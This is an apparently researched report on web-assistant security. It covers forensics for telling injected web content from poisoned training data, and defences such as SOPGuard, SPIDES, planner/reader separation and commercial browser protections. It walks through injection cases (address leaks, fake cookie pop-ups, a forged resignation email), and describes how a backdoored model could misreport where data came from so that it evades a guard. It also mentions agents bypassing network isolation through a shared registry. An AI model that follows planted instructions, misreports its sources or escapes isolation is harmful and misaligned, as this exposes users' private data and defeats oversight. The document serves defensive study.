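If Ines's address reaches a stranger, the developer needs to know whether the page or the model caused the leak. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the central difficulty of such investigations as separating causes that look alike from outside. In one of its examples, a regulator without access to the model can show that the harmful behaviour recurs but can't tell whether the model or its input causes it.

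Ordinary logs provide only some of the evidence needed to investigate an incident. According to *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a tool log can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, but the agent's own explanation is evidence only of what it said. David C recommends considering logs of the model's full input and output as well. To reproduce the incident, a developer would also need the user's request, any saved memory, the model's version and settings, and a copy of the page exactly as the model received it, since the live page may have changed.

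With these records, the developer could replay the session, changing one thing at a time. The table lists the expected results, based on how the two attacks work.

| Replay | Ordinary injection | Backdoor with its trigger on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, suspicious passage removed | Leak stops | Leak stops |
| Clean model, original page | Leak may continue | Leak stops |
| Same model, any address in the passage changed | Data goes to the new address | Data goes to the address learned in training |

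The first replay can't distinguish poisoned training data from malicious web content. Removing the odd phrase about stitching from the tent listing stops the leak, just as removing a hostile review does, so the phrase looks like an injection. MELON could also mistake the phrase for an injection, since a trigger on the page might cause the leak in both of its runs.

The second replay is more informative but can also mislead. A clean model might refuse only because it resists injections better, and a supposedly clean model might leak because it shares a poisoned base model with the suspect. An attack that rarely works may also fail in every replay by chance. The third replay would misclassify the backdoor that Chen, Li and colleagues built. That backdoor makes the model follow any instruction between two triggers, so the data would go wherever the page directed it. To detect this backdoor,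 the developer would have to remove the triggers and leave the instruction in place.

No published method appears to have been tested on distinguishing attacks caused by poisoned training data from those caused by malicious web content. Existing tools mostly assume one cause from the start. *ContextCite* (2024) ranks the parts of a model's input by their influence on its output. It ranked the injection first more than 95% of the time, but a phrase that triggers behavior learned from poisoned training data would also be influential. *AttnTrace* (2025) assumes that the attacker planted text in the input, and *PromptLocate* (2025) searches for the injected passage. *PIShield* (2025) notes that another method must detect the attack before such tools can be used.

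Other tools trace bad behaviour back to the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) identified poisoned fine-tuning examples with nearly 100% precision in a test where 5% of the data was poisoned. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) does similar work for programming assistants, but only for errors caused by a backdoor. A developer could run both kinds of tool on the same incident, but each might identify a different plausible cause.

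Malicious web content and poisoned training data sometimes both contribute to leaks. In Boisvert and colleagues' environment-poisoning experiment, the student model already followed the hidden text in some tasks, and fine-tuning on poisoned traces made it do so far more often. Replays could measure that difference, but they could not show whether the page or the training caused any single leak.

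## Tests of designs that limit what a compromised assistant can do

Detectors are meant to keep hostile text away from the model. Other designs limit what the assistant can read, send or change, on the expectation that some hostile text will get through. Detectors' poor results on SOPBench make such limits attractive. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on the benchmark, and none combined few misses with few false alarms. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the attacked pages, depending on the site, and flagged 7% to 39% of clean ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that models can plan, but mechanisms independent of the model should enforce limits on what it carries out.

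### SOPGuard on one leak

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, an addition to BrowserOS that applies the same-origin policy to the assistant. In the earlier example of Ines's tent order, a hostile Reddit post contains an instruction for the assistant to include her delivery address in its reply.

1. The assistant reads the order page, and SOPGuard stores the page's text with the shop's origin as its label.
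2. The assistant tells Ines where the tent is going. SOPGuard asks the model which stored items this answer came from and gives the answer their labels.
3. The assistant tries to type a reply containing the address. SOPGuard compares the labels on that text with Reddit's origin.
4. The two differ, so SOPGuard pauses the assistant and shows Ines a pop-up that names both sites and lets her approve or deny the transfer.

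If the text $x$ came from a set of stored items $J_x$, and $O_j$ is the set of origins attached to item $j$, then

$$O_x = \bigcup_{j \in J_x} O_j, \qquad \text{and SOPGuard warns if some } o \in O_x \text{ differs from } o(w),$$

where $w$ is the page the assistant is writing to.

The difficult part is working out $J_x$, and SOPGuard relies on the model's judgement to do it. Assuming that every page in the history contributed would be more cautious, but then anything the assistant typed elsewhere after visiting the shop would raise a warning. Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with human ones, scoring a perfect match as 1. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 on average, even when the data came from ten origins.

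SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to zero, both with and without an attacker. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. Task success did not change detectably on four benchmarks, although five runs per comparison may be too few to detect a small drop.

The researchers don't count a transfer that the user approves as a violation, so the zero doesn't cover a user who clicks "Approve" without reading. They also tried adaptive attacks, which used planted text meant to make the model attribute the stolen data to the hostile page alone. The best of these raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts.

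### Leaks within one site

In October 2026, Zverev and colleagues objected that SOPGuard misses leaks within a single origin. In their example, a hostile direct message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile share an origin, so SOPGuard raised no warning, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. SOPGuard also interrupted a harmless task, asking for approval in all 25 runs when the assistant had to carry a product's name from one site to another to check a discount.

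Their alternative, SPIDES, uses information-flow control, in which rules outside the model track where data came from and restrict where it may go. It puts two labels on individual parts of a page. One records whether the site's operator vouches for the content, and the other lists the origins that may receive it. In Ines's shop, the price of a tent would be trusted and public, a customer's review would be untrusted and public, and her address would be trusted but readable only by her and the shop. The shop has to write these labels into its pages. SPIDES accepts them only from sites on the user's trusted list and treats everything else as untrusted and public.

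SPIDES also keeps a single label covering everything the model has seen so far. This label starts as trusted and public. If showing the model an element would make the label stricter, SPIDES shows a placeholder instead. The model can copy the placeholder into a form without seeing what it stands for, or pass it to a second model that has no tools. It can also ask to see the contents, but then the stricter label applies for the rest of the session.

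Before each action, SPIDES checks two conditions:

$$P_T:\ \text{nothing untrusted is in the model's context or in the action's input}$$

$$P_F:\ o \in R_{\mathrm{ctx}} \cap R_{\mathrm{arg}}$$

Here $o$ is the destination's origin, $R_{\mathrm{ctx}}$ is the set of readers allowed to receive everything the model has seen, and $R_{\mathrm{arg}}$ is the set allowed to receive the hidden data in the action. The rules depend on the action:

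- Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site requires $P_T$, because the user may be logged in there.
- The same actions on an untrusted site require either $P_T$ or $P_F$, as does filling in a form on any site without submitting it.
- SPIDES always blocks tools that run code in the browser.

If an action fails the check, SPIDES asks the user. In the recovery-email attack, the assistant could type the address into the profile, since both are on the same site. But publishing the address requires a click on "Save changes", which fails $P_T$ once the model has read the hostile message.

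If the labels are correct, SPIDES guarantees that untrusted data can't influence an action in the user's account without approval, and that private data can't reach an unauthorised site without approval if untrusted content influenced the transfer. These guarantees don't rely on the model to resist hostile text.

### How SPIDES performed

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They used five models and ran everything five times. Fifty of the attacks planted instructions. Whenever the instructions reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's reply with the actions the attacker wanted. The other six attacks planted false data, and for those the researchers used the model's real replies.

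No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The test assumed that the model always obeyed the attacker, so the SOPGuard figures indicate how much protection the rules provide on their own. They don't predict how often real leaks would occur, because a real model might have refused some of the attacker's instructions.

SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it completed about 77%, as inferred from the published scores, compared with 88% without a defence. With Claude Opus 5.5, it completed 67%, compared with 58% without a defence. Some tasks included login details or phishing messages that triggered the provider's safety filters and led to refusals. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the material from the main model. The estimated cost per task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66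 to $0.37–$1.42.

The main obstacle to using SPIDES is that websites have to label their pages and keep the labels correct. Zverev and colleagues compare these labels to the accessibility information many sites already provide. A missing label can leave data unprotected, and a dishonest site on the user's trusted list can label an attacker's text as trusted. SPIDES also identifies readers only by site, so it can't distinguish Ines's friend from a stranger on the same social network. All the labels in MicroNet were correct, so the results don't show how SPIDES would perform when real websites mislabel their pages.

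### Separating the planner from the reader

SPIDES builds on an idea the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the task without seeing untrusted content and a second model reads that content but can't act. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, turns the plan into a program. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), CaMeL derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so text the assistant reads later can't change that sequence.

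This is difficult on the web because the planner has to plan for pages it can't see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a complete program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. A second model then looked at the screen and supplied the information the program needed, such as whether a cookie banner was visible. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for the text-based tasks used in earlier tests of CaMeL.

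The separation made the assistant much less capable. On the first attempt, the system completed 31 (28%) of the 109 automatically scored benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation. When allowed five attempts at each task, it completed 62 (57%).

An attacker can't add a step to a finished plan but can influence which branch the assistant follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advert. The plan already included a step for handling cookie pop-ups, so the reader model located the fake one and the program clicked it, which took the assistant to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack for simple adverts but not for more elaborate ones. A second model used as a check could not reliably tell fake pop-ups from real ones without also blocking legitimate work.

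*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planner sees the page with its untrusted parts covered by labelled blanks. To learn what is behind a blank, the planner asks the reader a question and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. Ines's assistant could ask whether a reviewer found the tent waterproof. Because the answer must be yes or no, it can't include the reviewer's instruction to send out delivery details.

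On ten imitation websites, this design, known as UCM, preserved the assistant's task success and cost 5% to 84% more. It also blocked every attack in a strengthened version of WASP. On a working copy of GitLab, some tasks required actual text from an untrusted area, such as a description of a requested feature. The assistant could complete these only when the user could approve the text first.

A false "yes" can still mislead the planner. In the MicroNet tests, none of the 50 attacks that planted instructions worked against UCM, but the six attacks that planted false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. A hostile seller could plant false data to make the assistant choose the wrong tent.

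UCM needs labels too, but fewer than SPIDES. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three real sites by hand and covered all the untrusted areas with 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had a model write the rules from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that nothing on the page could mislead it. The model missed none of the types of untrusted content on Reddit but about 10.5% of those on GitLab. An attacker who can post in an area the model missed can reach the planner directly.

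### Protections in released products

Commercial assistants use parts of these designs without requiring websites to label anything. In December 2025, Parker described four protections for Chrome's agent:

- A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the web page.
- A gating function limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type.
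- A fixed check restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because a made-up address can carry private data.
- The agent asks the user before it visits banking or medical sites, and it tries to ask before purchases and messages.

The full design hides unrelated frames, but Chrome's first version tracked only the second list of sites. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini could still read a frame from another site. Parker gives no attack success rates for any of the four protections.

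OpenAI's Atlas relied more on fixed limits and on the user. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other programs and files on the computer. On financial sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. In logged-out mode, it worked without the user's existing cookies, so a hostile page could not use the agent to read their email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommended this mode for any task that didn't need an account. A shopper could use it to compare tents but not to check an order in their account.

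When Atlas was released, Willison wrote that its main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" the agent. OpenAI later described attacks found by its own automated attacker. In one, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI trained a new model against such attacks, but said the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

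OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, Hale reported in July in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026). It moved some of Atlas's features to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). The extension can read open tabs and control websites, International Business Times reported in October in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026).

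ChatGPT also has a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes how it can log in to a site without revealing the password to the model. Since 2 December, OpenAI's dots, assistants that keep working between chats, have also been able to use saved logins. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026) notes that the user approves the login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Hiding the password makes it harder to steal, but a hostile page could still misuse the open session.

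Perplexity blocks Comet's agent from opening local files and lets users block the agent from websites they choose. Claude in Chrome asks before sensitive actions unless the user has turned this off. These controls rely on requests coming from the user, but a malicious extension can fake those requests.

### Whether users read confirmations

Most of these designs fall back on asking the user, but their tests didn't measure how real people respond. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that users would not approve malicious text. Testers at Trail of Bits expect, based on experience rather than measurement, that people will accept long previews without reading them, which would make the check "security theater". They think previews work better for short content.

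If users approve a fifth of malicious requests, a fifth of the attacks that depend on approval will succeed. The number of harmless requests probably matters too, because users who see many of them could easily get into the habit of approving requests. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and SOPGuard for 0.22. Someone who completed ten tasks a day with SPIDES would see about 18 requests, almost all of them harmless.

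Approval requests can't protect users who never see them. LayerX's extension sent Claude approval messages itself, and Zenity's hostile email worked even though Claude was supposed to ask before acting.

### If the model itself is poisoned

The published tests of SOPGuard, SPIDES, UCM and Foerster and colleagues' planner did not include a poisoned model, so we can only reason about how each would perform with one. Much depends on whether the trigger is in untrusted page text, like the odd phrase about stitching in the tent listing, or in the user's own request.

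SOPGuard looks vulnerable in both cases because it relies on the model to report where its output came from. An attacker could train the model to leak the address and report that it came from no stored item. Unless SOPGuard already had a matching entry for the text, $O_x$ would be empty and Ines would see no warning. The cautious rule that Wang and colleagues rejected, which counts every page in the history, would not depend on accurate reports from the model.

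Trail of Bits proposes a rule of this kind but reports no test of it. The browser lists the origin of every page and file that has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the assistant may send requests anywhere. If it has one origin, the assistant may send requests only there, and if it has two or more, the assistant may send none. Ordinary code can enforce this, so a poisoned model could not send an address it had read on the shop's site to another server. The rule would also severely limit ordinary use, since Ines's assistant could not open a second shop's site after reading a page from the first.

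SPIDES should work well when the trigger is in text that the site has labelled as untrusted. Either the model never sees the trigger, or it requests that text and the stricter rules then apply to everything it does. The MicroNet test approximates this case because it replaced the model's replies with the attacker's actions.

If the trigger is in Ines's own request, nothing untrusted has entered the context, so $P_T$ holds. SPIDES requires only $P_T$ to send data to an untrusted site without asking her. A poisoned model could therefore put the placeholder for her address into a link to the attacker's server, and SPIDES would open the link. Requiring $P_F$ as well would stop this, but SPIDES would then need approval for many transfers that users had asked for. Zverev and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the model and its provider are trustworthy.

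The planner designs have the same weakness. The planner never receives untrusted text, so a trigger there can't activate a backdoor in it, but a trigger in the user's request could make a backdoored planner write a leak into the plan. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the planner. Someone could inspect the plan before it runs, although a leak might be hard to spot in 213 lines. Foerster and colleagues also left out the original CaMeL's rules about where data may go, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to check.

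Chrome's check on web addresses should stop a backdoor that sends data in a made-up address, wherever the trigger is, but it would not stop one that types the data into a form on an approved site. The User Alignment Critic offers less assurance because Google built it with Gemini, and a poisoned base model could affect both the planner and the critic. Logged-out mode limits the damage more simply, because even a poisoned model can't read accounts the assistant isn't logged in to.

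Rules outside the model can also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes agents that used a shared software registry to bypass network restrictions and to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. It argues that such cases expose faults in particular barriers but don't show that barriers are useless.

### Checking where data and weights came from

Supply-chain measures try to keep a poisoned model out of the assistant in the first place. One is to sign the weights. The publisher computes a short fingerprint $H(W)$ of the weight file $W$ and signs it with a secret key $k$. The developer who downloads a file $W'$ checks it with the publisher's public key $K$:

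$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(H(W)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_K(H(W'), s) = \text{true}.$$

The signature check fails if even one weight has changed since the publisher signed the model file. A valid signature therefore confirms who signed the file and that it is intact, but not that the model is clean, because a publisher can also sign a model after planting a backdoor or unknowingly training on poisoned data.

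Data provenance is a record of where training data came from. For a trace, it could include who collected it, when, on which pages and with which teacher model. A developer can use the record to reject data from unknown suppliers. Fingerprints can show whether someone has altered a trace since it was collected, but not whether it was already bad at that point. For example, the fingerprint of a Wikipedia snapshot would still match if the snapshot contained vandalism when it was taken.

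Environment poisoning would pass these checks without anyone falsifying a provenance record. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, the developer's own teacher model recorded the 1,242 poisoned samples while browsing the sites it was sent to. Once someone identified a poisoned sample, the developer could use its provenance record to look up the page it came from, find every trace recorded there, and retrain the model without them.
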